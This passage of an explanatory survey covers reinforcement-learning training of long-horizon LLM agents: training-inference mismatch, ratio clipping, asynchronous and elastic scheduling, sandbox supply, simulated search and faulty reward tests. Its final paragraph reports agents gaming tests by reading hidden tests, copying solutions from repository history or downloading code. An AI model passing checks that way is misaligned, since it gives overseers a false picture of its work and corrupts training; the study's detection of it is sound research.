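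### Whether the remedies work on larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. *RAGEN-2* includes one Sokoban experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, in which filtering raised success by 4.6 points. The largest model, trained with SimpleTIR, has 32 billion parameters and scored 59.9 on AIME 2024. However, Xue and colleagues compared remedies only on their 7-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter result therefore shows that SimpleTIR can work at that size, but not what would have happened without it.

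Even that model has far fewer parameters than Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Moonshot AI's results show that developers can keep tool-use training stable enough to produce a very large working model, but not that any of these remedies made it possible.

Some causes may matter less in larger models. Tool output is less likely to be unfamiliar to a strong model, which is also less likely to lose the ability to write tool calls. But loose clipping and nearly identical rewards are problems with the training method and could affect a model of any size. Numerical or version differences between the model that generates episodes and the one being trained can also cause a collapse.

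## When the model being trained differs from the model that acted

Large training systems rarely meet the on-policy assumption exactly. One program usually generates the episodes while another computes the updates, and the two can give the same token different probabilities. The text, its context or the model's weights may also have changed by the time of the update. These differences all affect the importance ratio, and in a long episode their effects can build up over many thousands of tokens.

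### Two programs with the same weights

Developers generate text with an inference engine such as vLLM, which is built for speed, and compute updates with separate training software such as FSDP. In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues showed that the two can assign very different probabilities to the same token, even with identical weights. In their experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, some tokens had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also reports cases where the most likely next token differed between the two kinds of software.

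Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. This usually has little effect, but in a Mixture-of-Experts model it can change which sub-networks, or experts, process a token, and the rest of the calculation then diverges.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw output scores from both programs. In an ordinary model, the differences stayed close to zero, as expected from rounding. In a Mixture-of-Experts model, most were too, but a few were very large, especially where the programs had chosen different experts in many layers. Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 use this design, so the problem is likely to be worse in very large models.

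*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Mixture-of-Experts model with 744 billion parameters, describes a similar problem. For each token, the model's attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions. Some fast routines for this could select different positions for the same input, and with them, performance fell drastically after only a few updates. Switching to a slightly slower routine that always selected the same positions solved the problem.

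Researchers also came to suspect that the mismatch contributed to collapses in multi-turn training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance used GRPO to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve problems with tools over several turns. Four runs collapsed after a period of stable learning, and the usual fixes did not help. Some of these runs made only one update per batch of 1,024 episodes, so reusing old data could not explain their collapse. However, GRPO itself could still have been the cause, as the Turn-PPO experiments suggested.

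### When the text or context changes

The training program needs the exact tokens the model chose. Agent software often passes text instead, and there may be several ways to split that text back into tokens. Suppose the support agent writes "refund" as two tokens, "ref" and "und". If the training program re-encodes the word as one token, it calculates the probability of a choice the model never made. Every later token also shifts one position earlier, so advantages can end up attached to the wrong tokens.

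GLM-5's developers avoided this with a token-in-token-out gateway, a program that handles every request to the inference engine and records the exact tokens it produces. The training program uses this record instead of re-encoding the text. The developers found this critical when episodes arrived in fragments or ended early, which makes token boundaries harder to reconstruct.

The context can also change between turns. If a harness replaces a long history with a summary, the model chooses its next action from the summary. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, point out that the training program may then evaluate that action using the full history. With h as the full history and φ(h) as the summary, it calculates the first of these ratios when it should calculate the second:

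π_θ(a | h) / π_old(a | φ(h))

π_θ(a | φ(h)) / π_old(a | φ(h))

Suppose the summary omits the customer's delivery address, and the support agent asks for it with probability 0.3. Given the full history, which includes the address, the same model might ask with probability 0.01. The first ratio is then about 0.03, even though the weights have not changed.

The solution is to save the context that the model actually saw. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes training software that does this automatically. If a new request begins with all the tokens recorded so far, the software adds to the existing record. Otherwise it starts a new segment, which shares the reward of the whole episode.

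They used this to train a 30-billion-parameter model that operates a desktop computer and keeps at most 20 screenshots in its context. Its success rate on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, rose from 51.0% to 56.2% over 428 updates. An agent can therefore learn while its context keeps changing, though the gain came from the whole training system, not just segmentation.

### When the weights change during an episode

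Many systems keep updating the model while slow episodes are still running, so that hardware does not sit idle. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which the inference engine pauses, loads the new weights and resumes each unfinished reply where it stopped. A single episode can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Keeping every old version to recalculate token probabilities would be impractical for a model the size of GLM-5, so its developers saved each token's probability when the engine generated it.

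Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of old weights from the effect of different software:

log( π_θ / q ) = log( π_θ / π_old ) + log( π_old / q )

Here q is the inference engine's probability for a token under the old weights, π_old is the training program's probability under the same weights, and π_θ is the training program's probability under the current weights. The first term on the right is the policy lag and the second is the numerical discrepancy. If the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.21 and 0.24, the total log ratio is 0.18, of which 0.13 is policy lag and 0.05 is numerical discrepancy.

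In experiments with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the numerical part stayed roughly constant while the lag grew. The lag can also compound, because a biased update moves the policy further from the version that generated the data, which increases the bias in the next update.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the mismatch is fixed numerical noise, reporting that its size depends on the model's current weights and that smaller updates suppress it. This may be compatible with the findings of Li, Zhou and Lan. Their runs lasted only 40 updates and did not include a late collapse, so their results cannot rule out a numerical discrepancy that grows later in training.

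### How small errors grow with length

An error too small to matter for one token can become large over an episode. An episode's importance ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If each token's log ratio has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, which changes the token's probability by about 1%, then the error in the log ratio of an n-token episode has a standard deviation of 0.01√n.

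The last column below shows how much of a batch would effectively count if the developer weighted each episode by its exact ratio, assuming normally distributed errors. If a few episodes receive most of the weight, a large batch gives little more information than those few.

| Tokens in episode | Standard deviation of log ratio | Typical factor | Effective share of a very large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
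| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 24 | 0.005% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 22,000 | Practically none |

At 10,000 tokens, the typical ratio is off by a factor of about 3, and 1,000 episodes provide about as much information as 370 would if the two models matched. At a million tokens, the ratio is off by a factor of about 22,000, and a single episode would usually dominate the batch. Errors in the same direction would grow even faster, in proportion to n instead of √n.

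An error of 0.01 per token does not seem pessimistic. In a short run with GLM-5.2, a model with about 750 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues recorded an average gap of 0.00029 to 0.0012 between the inference engine's log probabilities and the training program's. The measure's name in their logs suggests that it is a KL divergence, the average log ratio between two sets of probabilities. For small, normally distributed errors, the KL divergence is half the variance, so the standard deviation would be 0.024 to 0.049 per token.

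Over 10,000 tokens, the typical factor would then be between 11 and 130. In practice, a few tokens probably account for much of the gap, so most episodes would be affected less than this and a few much more.

### Correcting exactly or approximately

Weighting each episode by its exact ratio makes the update right on average, whatever the length. The difficulty is variance. Li and Liu (2025), two of the researchers who investigated the ByteDance collapses, show that it can grow as

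(1 + χ²)^T

where T is the number of tokens and χ² measures the largest average mismatch at a token. An error with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a χ² of about 0.0001. The expression is then about 2.7 at 10,000 tokens and about 10⁴³ at a million.

The usual alternative is to multiply each token's update by that token's own ratio. These ratios are mostly close to 1, so the variance is much lower, but the correction is incomplete. In the earlier importance sampling example, the current policy asked about order numbers twice as often as the old one, so correcting each token doubles the weight of the question. But the agent's actions after the customer answers still get half the weight they should, because the correction doesn't account for how much more often the current policy reaches that point.

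Li and Liu show that the resulting bias can grow with the square of the length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work through an example using the classical limit on the error in the predicted improvement:

error ≤ T(T − 1)δ

where δ is the largest KL divergence at any token. If δ is 0.0001, the limit is about 1 for a reply of 100 tokens and 1,677 for one of 4,096 tokens. Since the reward in this example never exceeds 1, the second limit guarantees nothing. The researchers derived tighter limits, but the best figure in their worked example is still 4.1. These are worst cases, and training often works without a guarantee, but they show why a mismatch that is safe for short replies may not be safe for long episodes.

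Even one token's ratio can be very large, particularly when the two programs use different experts. Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which caps each ratio at a fixed value. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the conference version of their work, reports that this stabilised training even when the inference engine stored numbers at much lower precision. The cap introduces bias, but leaving the ratios uncapped could be worse. In measurements from a trained Mixture-of-Experts model, Yu and colleagues found that their upper limit on the update's error was more than 20 times as high with exact correction of each token as with no correction.

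A fixed cap also affects similar mismatches differently. Suppose the training program gives a token three times the odds that the inference engine gave it. If the training program's probability is 0.99, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.02, but if its probability is 0.1, the ratio is 2.8. A cap of 2 changes only the second ratio, so most of the bias falls on tokens to which the model gave low probability.

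Yu and colleagues therefore use a cap that depends on the training program's probability p:

1 + λ(1 − p)

where λ is a setting the developer chooses. Their method had the best average score on five mathematics tests with each of three Mixture-of-Experts models. The tests measured mathematical reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about long tasks with tools.

The best correction also depends on where the mismatch comes from. Li, Zhou and Lan trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The inference engine used low-precision numbers in one condition and kept the initial weights for all 40 updates in the other. The table shows accuracy after training. Ordinary on-policy training raised accuracy from 8.2% to 46.5%.

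| Correction | Low-precision engine | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Ratio capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering removes a side effect of learning from another model's tokens by subtracting it from the update. Giving every possible next token the same advantage has no effect on average when a policy learns from its own tokens, but when the tokens come from a model with different probabilities, it moves the policy towards or away from that model.

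This correction was enough to match on-policy training when the mismatch came from low precision. With old weights, even the best correction left accuracy 14 points lower. The researchers' own method, which also clips the lag and can send fresh weights to the engine, scored 31.7%. So, at least in small models with this much staleness, corrections can prevent a collapse without recovering everything the model would have learned from fresh data.

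### Clipping on both sides

GLM-5's developers chose a simple correction for training agents. They compare the current policy's probability for a token with the one the engine saved, and call the result r. The token's update then has the weight

f(r) = r if 1 − ε_low < r < 1 + ε_high, and 0 otherwise

Ordinary PPO stops an update only when the policy has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. Double-sided clipping excludes every token outside the limits, whatever its advantage. The table compares PPO's usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 with the limits of 0.2 and 4 used in a later experiment with coding agents.

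| Ratio | Advantage | Weight under PPO | Weight under double-sided clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Negative | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Positive | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | Positive | 0.1 | 0 |

The first row is the most important because PPO gives full weight to high ratios in failed episodes, a weakness SimpleTIR identified for improbable tokens after tool output. A change of experts can also produce high ratios. If the engine gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900, although the policy may not have learned anything. Double-sided clipping removes that token.

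GLM-5's developers also discard an episode if its oldest part comes from a policy version too many updates behind the current one. With a limit of eight updates, for example, they would discard an episode that began under version 100 and finished under version 106 if the policy had reached version 110, even though the last part was only four updates old. They also clear the optimizer's record of past gradients whenever the engine receives new weights, because the new episodes come from a different policy.

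Discarding old episodes may give the policy less practice on the tasks that take longest, because long episodes are more likely to exceed the age limit. Trust Region Masking has a similar problem because it discards a whole episode if a single token exceeds its limit. If one token in 100,000 exceeds that limit, this rule removes about 10% of episodes with 10,000 tokens and nearly all episodes with a million.

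GLM-5's developers report that double-sided clipping made training more stable. The finished model scored about 20% higher than GLM-4.7 on average across eight benchmarks, but that is weak evidence that clipping improved performance, because GLM-5 also had twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5, new data and a new attention mechanism.

### Training on one episode at a time

GRPO adds to the staleness because it compares a group of attempts at the same task. If seven attempts finish in ten minutes and the eighth takes two hours, the first seven have to wait while the policy keeps changing. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, SAO, that uses one attempt per task, so it can train on each episode as soon as it finishes.

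SAO needs a critic because it has no group to compare against. The researchers first train the critic on a large amount of data, then update it twice for every policy update. They also freeze its attention layers, where they had found most of the instability. When the critic assigns credit, it links the last token of one action to the first token of the next, skipping the tool output in between.

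Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could use Python to solve math problems. Training with ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and the GRPO scores below are from before that point.

| Training | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 80.4% | 53.3% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% |
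| GRPO with double-sided clipping | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO came with double-sided clipping, which also let training continue far beyond update 160. Using single attempts and a critic added about four points on each test. The two methods performed similarly until about update 400, so most of the difference would not have appeared in a shorter experiment.

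On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, the original model solved 23.0%, the model trained using GRPO with double-sided clipping solved 27.0%, and the model trained using SAO solved 29.8%. SAO's lead over GRPO is 14 repairs, small enough that chance could explain it.

Training the critic in advance seems to matter. Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese retailer JD.com, reproduced SAO without this step because SAO's developers had not released their trained critic. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with Python. Their version was 6.0 points behind GRPO after 100 updates and only 1.4 points ahead after 500. The early deficit may have arisen because, when policy training began, the critic's predictions were less accurate than predicting the average reward every time.

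On single-turn mathematics, their version was 11.1 points behind after 200 updates and still 1.7 points behind after 500. This suggests that a critic is most useful when an episode contains several distinct decisions. The researchers therefore used GRPO's group comparisons until the critic became accurate enough, then switched to single attempts.

### Correcting whole turns

Another way to reduce noise is to use one ratio for each turn. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, do this in a method called SORL. For turn k, with L tokens, the ratio is

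w_k = exp( (1/L) Σ_t log ρ_t )

where ρ_t is the ratio of each token in the turn. This is the geometric mean of the tokens' ratios. If one token in a 100-token turn has a ratio of 10 and the others have a ratio of 1, w_k is only 1.02.

SORL and Turn-PPO both apply their ratios to a turn, but the ratios behave very differently. In the earlier example, where 200 tokens each become 0.2% more likely, Turn-PPO clips the update, but SORL's ratio is only 1.002 and stays within the limits. Turn-PPO therefore restricts how much the probability of the whole reply can change, while SORL mainly stops a few unusual tokens from dominating.

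The researchers developed SORL after studying a failed PPO run in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use a search engine. Around update 245, ratios for tokens that marked the output format began to vary widely. Between updates 250 and 300, the critic's advantages became erratic, valid tool calls collapsed, and the gradient then grew very large. SORL's second mechanism weakens updates when clipping suggests the data is unreliable.

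On search and medical questions, SORL performed as well as or better than standard PPO and GRPO, and avoided their collapses. But the failed run had both noisy ratios and an unreliable critic, so it does not show which started the collapse.

RTPO trains on the turns of an episode in reverse order. It first runs a complete episode, then returns to the start of the last turn and tries several alternatives. After training on these, it moves back one turn and repeats the process, with the improved policy completing each new attempt. It saves the exact context for every turn, and all the alternatives it compares begin from the same situation.

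This sequence could help with plans that need several unusual steps. In the earlier example, asking for order numbers was worthwhile only if the support agent then compared delivery addresses, which it did 5% of the time. If an episode included the question, seven attempts at the next turn would have a 30% chance of including at least one comparison. The agent could learn from that comparison before RTPO evaluated the decision to ask the question.

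Li, Cao and colleagues report that RTPO did 21.50% better than methods that score whole episodes and 10.76% better than methods that score turns. They also prove that it converges to the best policy under certain conditions. The proof assumes the policy for later turns stays fixed while training moves to earlier ones. In a language model, all turns normally share the same weights, so training on the first turn can change the model's behaviour on the last.

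RTPO also takes a lot of compute. Seven alternatives at each turn of a ten-turn episode require 70 partial episodes, which together contain about as many turns as 38 complete ones. The developer must also be able to restore the environment to its state before each turn, which is possible with a simulated shop but not with a real customer.

### Long runs and very large models

Developers have used some of these corrections to train released models far larger than those in most experiments. GLM-5's training used the token gateway and double-sided clipping, and Hou and colleagues report that GLM-5.2's developers used SAO to train it for agent tasks. Liu, Li and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted a related rule they developed, which discards episodes based on the geometric mean of their tokens' ratios. These examples show that the corrections are practical at that scale, but the comparisons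 measuring how much SAO and SORL help were run on models with 30 billion parameters or fewer.

Hu and colleagues' *MOLT* reports the longest test of stability with tools. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with up to ten turns of Python. The episodes typically came from a version of the model about eight updates old. The software reweighted each token using the probability saved when it was generated, and discarded episodes where the old and current models' probabilities differed too much.

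The run lasted 1,464 updates, compared with 160 for GRPO in Hou and colleagues' experiment. Average accuracy on three tests rose from 46.4% at update 50 to 66.4% at update 1,450, and stayed between 63.7% and 66.8% from update 1,000 to update 1,450. The run shows that training on old data can be stable, but because the two experiments used different training methods, it doesn't show which part of the system made it stable.

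In a separate test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on slightly old episodes gave 48.8% accuracy after 6,000 updates, compared with 48.9% when training waited for every episode to finish. Modest staleness therefore need not reduce learning the way severe staleness did in the Countdown experiment.

The run with GLM-5.2 lasted only 28 updates. The mismatch stayed small enough that the software discarded no episodes, probably in part because it recorded which experts the inference engine chose and used the same ones during training. But the average reward stayed level at about 0.56, so the run is better evidence of agreement between the two programs than of learning. It was also too short to reveal the kind of collapse that appeared in smaller models after 130 to 300 updates.

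## The time, machines and environments that long episodes need

Developers accept old data, and the corrections it requires, because otherwise expensive processors would sit idle while the slowest episodes finish. Long episodes also need environments to run in. A coding agent needs a working copy of a program and its tests, and a research agent needs something to search. When these environments fail, they waste machine time and can give the model the wrong reward.

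### One update on the clock

Suppose the online shop trains a coding agent to change its checkout program so that customers can't accidentally order twice. Four machines each run one attempt. Starting a sandbox takes 2 minutes, scoring an attempt takes 5 minutes, and updating the model takes 15 minutes using all four machines. Three attempts finish within an hour, but in the fourth the agent keeps rerunning a slow set of tests. The table shows times in minutes from the start.

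| Machine | Sandbox ready | Attempt ends | Score ready | Update starts | Time idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 45 | 185 | 140 |
| B | 2 | 50 | 55 | 185 | 130 |
| C | 2 | 60 | 65 | 185 | 120 |
| D | 2 | 180 | 185 | 185 | 0 |

The update ends at minute 200. By then the machines have spent 390 of their 800 machine-minutes, nearly half, waiting for machine D, because GRPO can't use the first three scores until the fourth arrives. Stopping every attempt after an hour would save two hours, but the model would never train on solutions that take longer.

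Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, timed 3,699 attempts at software repairs. The average attempt took 920 seconds, including 841 for the agent's own work, 22 for setting up the sandbox and 36 for scoring. However, one setup in a hundred took more than four and a half minutes, and one scoring in a hundred took more than 15 minutes.

To find out how hard the tasks were, the same team also ran a large set of attempts in batches, and each batch had to finish before the next could start. This caused 31 stalls. The median stall lasted 39 minutes and the longest lasted over two hours.

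The waiting can also get worse as the model learns, because its attempts can get longer. In one training run, the average attempt grew from 47 turns to 83, and from 43,500 tokens to 90,900.

### Keeping the machines busy

The timetable above is synchronous, meaning all the machines generate episodes, wait for the last one to finish and then update the model together. In an asynchronous schedule, some machines only generate and others only train. Machine A would start another task at minute 45, and the training machines would update the model whenever enough groups were complete.

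Du and colleagues ran both schedules for 7.5 hours. The synchronous run completed three updates and the asynchronous run seven. The asynchronous run also had faster processors for its updates, which explains part of the difference. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that each update takes 1.9 hours on the synchronous schedule and 1.0 on the asynchronous one.

Asynchronous schedules also leave machines idle, because the training machines often run out of finished episodes. In two of Du and colleagues' runs, the training machines spent 41% and 66% of the time waiting. *SANDMAN* (Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports that waiting for data took up 65% to 78% of the time per update in three large sets of coding runs.

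Uneven loads can cause delays even when there are enough machines. In *ARCTIC-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on one machine with eight GPUs, the processors that run and train the model. Six GPUs generated episodes and two trained the model. The software sent every turn of an episode to the same GPU so it could reuse its earlier calculations. At one point, one GPU was handling 186 requests while the others had 8 each.

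Groups with an episode on the busy GPU finished so late that the software discarded them as too old. When the team instead assigned each new group to the least busy GPU, without adding hardware, discarded episodes fell from 27 per update to 0.8, and the time per update fell from 22 minutes to 11.6.

### Letting machines change jobs

An elastic schedule lets machines switch between generating and training as the work changes. In the timetable, machines A, B and C could train on groups from other tasks while D kept generating, and D's group would join a later update.

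*QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Alibaba built for episodes lasting hours. The main task is NL2RepoBench, in which an agent writes a complete software project from a description. With a 122-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 model, the average episode took 1.93 hours, but the slowest of 16 attempts at the same task took 2.96 hours on average. Each update needs 32 groups of 16 attempts, or 512 episodes.

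QwenGyre divides the machines into cells, each large enough either to generate episodes or to hold a full copy of the model for training. A cell may leave generation only if

w ≤ C_R − C_e

where w is the number of unfinished episodes, including those waiting to start, C_R is the number that the generating cells can run at once, and C_e is the number that one cell can run. Wang and colleagues used eight cells with room for 144 episodes each, or 1,152 in total. The first cell can therefore switch once 1,008 episodes remain, and the second once 864 remain. Enough finished groups must also be ready for training.

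When a cell switches from generation to training, QwenGyre redirects model requests from that cell's episodes to another cell. The harness, files and running commands stay where they are, so the agent can keep working. The first cell to switch starts training on the finished groups, and cells that switch later copy its weights and join the same update. Switching takes less than nine seconds.

A system can look faster simply because it trains on older data, which has the statistical costs described earlier. Wang and colleagues therefore compared schedules at the same average age. Suppose a developer starts φ extra batches of episodes in advance, and makes μ updates before sending new weights to the generating machines. The average age of the data, in updates, is

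φ + (μ − 1)/2

The average age is 1.5 for an asynchronous schedule with φ = 1.5 and μ = 1, a synchronous schedule with φ = 0 and μ = 4, and QwenGyre with φ = 0.5 and μ = 3. The table compares schedules at this average age on 32 machines.

| Schedule | Hours for 12 updates |
|---|---|
| Asynchronous, 16 machines for each job | 25.1 |
| Asynchronous, 8 machines for training and 24 for generating | 27.0 |
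| Asynchronous, 16 for each job, training on each group as it finishes | 22.2 |
| Synchronous, all machines switch together | 23.2 |
| 28 machines switch together and 4 always generate, training on each group as it finishes | 19.2 |
| QwenGyre, eight cells switch separately | 16.1 |

Moving machines from training to generation made the asynchronous schedule slower, even though the training machines had been waiting for data. Episodes tended to finish in bursts, and the smaller training pool took longer to process each burst. No fixed split suits both the bursts and the quiet periods, which is the best argument for letting machines switch between training and generation. Each figure comes from only 12 updates, but the gap between QwenGyre and the ordinary schedules is large.

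### Episodes that branch

A harness's summaries, helper agents and retries can split one episode into many histories over several hours. Wang and colleagues describe an episode in which an agent building a Python package made 636 requests to the model. These requests formed ten separate histories containing 1,716 messages in total, of which 1,347 are distinct.

Training on all ten histories would count the repeated messages more than once and give more weight to episodes in which the agent delegated a lot of work. QwenGyre instead stores the histories as a tree with shared beginnings and selects at most five per episode, starting with the main agent's. It trains on each token only once and gives every episode the same total weight.

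Using only one history per episode led to lower scores and larger gradients. Using five gave about the same scores as using all of them and cut the time spent on training calculations by 25%. QwenGyre therefore speeds up training calculations for branching episodes, but it doesn't improve credit assignment, because all the selected histories still share the episode's advantage.

### The Qwen 3.8 run

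Wang and colleagues then used the system to train Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, on 192 machines in four cells. Each episode involved about 700,000 tokens. Over 48 updates, the model's pass rate on NL2RepoBench rose from 52.5% to 58.5%.

QwenGyre finished the run in 75.4 hours. The asynchronous schedule took 134.6 hours, 1.78 times as long, and the synchronous one took 91.5 hours, 1.21 times as long. QwenGyre's largest speedup over a synchronous schedule was 1.85 times, with the smaller Qwen 3.6 model on command-line tasks.

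The gain over the synchronous schedule was probably smaller because most episodes ended at about the same time, so few machines became free early enough to be useful elsewhere. In 61% of Qwen 3.8's groups, the slowest attempt took at least four hours, and many groups finished close to the time limit.

All three schedules produced similar training scores, so elastic scheduling saved time but did not make each update more effective. The six-point gain must come from the reinforcement learning. It may not extend to other work, because the paper reports results for this model on only one benchmark and the developers had built their own training tasks of the same kind. There is also no version trained on single replies for comparison.

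Forty-eight updates are also too few to rule out a late collapse. But the run is good evidence that developers can now train a very large model on hours-long episodes and improve it within a few days.

### Supplying the sandboxes

Amazon's Sandman service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks of October 2026. In one set of runs, demand averaged 1.8 new sandboxes per second but reached 132 in a single second when two runs started together.

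A cluster with plenty of spare processors can still fail under a burst of sandbox requests, because every sandbox also needs a network address and approval from shared services. In one set of 39 runs, those services failed during 12. Across all 39, only 69.5% of attempts to start an episode, including retries, obtained a sandbox, compared with 99.7% in the 27 runs without such failures.

Sandman spaces out the requests, spreads new sandboxes across machines and checks that each one works before handing it over. In one test it delivered 10,000 sandboxes in 308 seconds, while a tuned open-source alternative took 547. Sandman also deletes sandboxes that arrive after the training program has stopped waiting for them. Otherwise they can pile up, as in an earlier stress test where 5,904 abandoned sandboxes stayed until the whole job shut down.

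Each sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model to write its next action. In a sample from two sets of runs, this waiting took up 74% to 91% of the sandbox's lifetime. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost only 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs they serve, so most of the cost of a sandbox failure is usually the GPU time it wastes.

Faster sandboxes don't necessarily make training faster. In three pairs of runs, keeping sandboxes ready for scoring cut the average wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but reserved about two and a half times as much processor time. Updates after the first were 8.7 seconds shorter, with a margin of error of about 30 seconds. Other delays were much larger. Running the tests took 8% to 11% of the time per update when each attempt had one set of tests, and 38% in a group of runs where attempts had up to two.

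### Replacing the live web

Research agents depend on web search services that the developer does not control. One episode can require hundreds of searches, each costing money, and search companies limit how many requests a customer can make. Once training reaches that limit, adding GPUs no longer speeds it up.

Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from December 1, 2026, presents a 4-billion-parameter research agent that trained entirely on simulated search. In the technical report, *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues explain how they built the simulation. An existing research agent explores a collection of documents, such as financial filings, and writes a question and a way to check the answer. The program then predicts which searches an agent would make to answer that question, fetches the resulting web pages once, and adds them to a local collection. During training, the model searches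 only this collection.

| Measure | Live web | Simulated search |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent waiting for searches, per episode | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Cost of searches | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

The simulation cut waiting time 233-fold and search costs about 260-fold. Both kinds of training improved on the untrained model's score of 27.5%. The simulation's 2.8-point lead may be due to chance, but there is no sign that it made the agent worse at using the real web. Earlier research had found that training with local search did. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of pages matters, because their expanded collection worked better than a fixed one such as Wikipedia.

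They also found that training with a weaker search tool produced a better agent than training with a stronger one. With the weaker tool, the agent learned to keep searching. A simulation may therefore be useful even if it is worse than the service it replaces.

The 233-fold figure applies only to search. If an episode takes 20 minutes and 186 seconds of that is waiting for results, removing the wait makes the episode about 18% faster. The developer benefits more from being able to run many more episodes at once without reaching a limit. The method also requires copying the environment in advance, which is much easier for web pages than for customers.

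### When the score is wrong

An environment can also give an episode the wrong score. Suppose that two of the four attempts at the checkout task succeed, one fails, and the sandbox crashes during the fourth. If the program counts the crash as a failure, the successes receive advantages of +1 and the other two attempts receive −1. The model then learns to avoid the actions it took before the crash, which may all have been sensible. If the program leaves out the crashed attempt, the successes receive +0.71 and the real failure receives −1.41.

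Du and colleagues exclude such attempts, which made up between 2.4% and 7.1% of episodes, depending on the harness. Timeouts are harder to classify because either a slow machine or an inefficient agent can cause them. Scoring every timeout as zero may penalize the agent for slow tools, but ignoring them all gives it no incentive to finish in time.

Like KLong, QwenGyre gives partial credit for work left unfinished when time runs out. With the 122-billion-parameter model, 6.25% of episodes ended this way and still provided a useful score. QwenGyre excluded another 0.87% because they reached a second, overall limit before it could score them. Partial credit would be less useful for the double-charge complaint, because the agent has either settled it or not.

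In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the average validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 episodes had reached the scoring stage, and the researchers traced the problem to task setup. If the other 112 episodes counted as zero and the model still solved 55.6% of the tasks that ran, the average would have been 0.19, so setup failures could explain most of the fall. A developer who looked only at the average might have concluded that the model had collapsed and changed the training method unnecessarily.

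Tests can give wrong results even when every machine works. Yan and colleagues ran the official solutions to 500 software repair tasks under different conditions, and 15 passed under some and failed under others. For 11 of these, the result changed when the sandbox had no internet access. In two of the 500 tasks, a solution that changed nothing also passed. In another set of tasks, correct solutions failed because the scoring program stopped the tests after 300 seconds.

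Liu and colleagues found a more widespread problem in three public collections of coding tasks. The usual check is that a task's tests fail on the faulty program and pass with the official fix. Of 17,861 tasks that passed this check, 5,351 gave full reward to a plausible but wrong solution. In another 1,233, the tests required something that the task description never mentioned. After rewriting those descriptions and removing unsuitable tasks, the team had 7,500 of the original 21,099 tasks left.

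They then strengthened the tests for 4,889 of the tasks whose tests had accepted wrong solutions, and trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the same tasks with either the old or the new tests. After 200 updates, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 updates, yet it appeared to do better in training, mastering 40.9% of its tasks by update 250, against 29.0% for the other model. Most of the paper's comparisons use one run per setting, but this one suggests that a rising training reward can partly reflect how easy the tests are to pass.

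More careful scoring doesn't always produce a better model, however. In six pairs of runs at Amazon, a set of changes that included removing three faulty tasks lowered the average score on new tasks by 2.3 percentage points. Other changes in the set reused scoring sandboxes and made many attempts wait longer for a sandbox, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the score.

Agents can also pass the tests without solving the task. Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model 60 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In 19 attempts, the agent found the official solution in the project's stored history, downloaded code from the internet or read the hidden tests. It appeared to solve 39 tasks. When the team deleted the history and blocked internet access, they found no cheating, and the agent solved 30.

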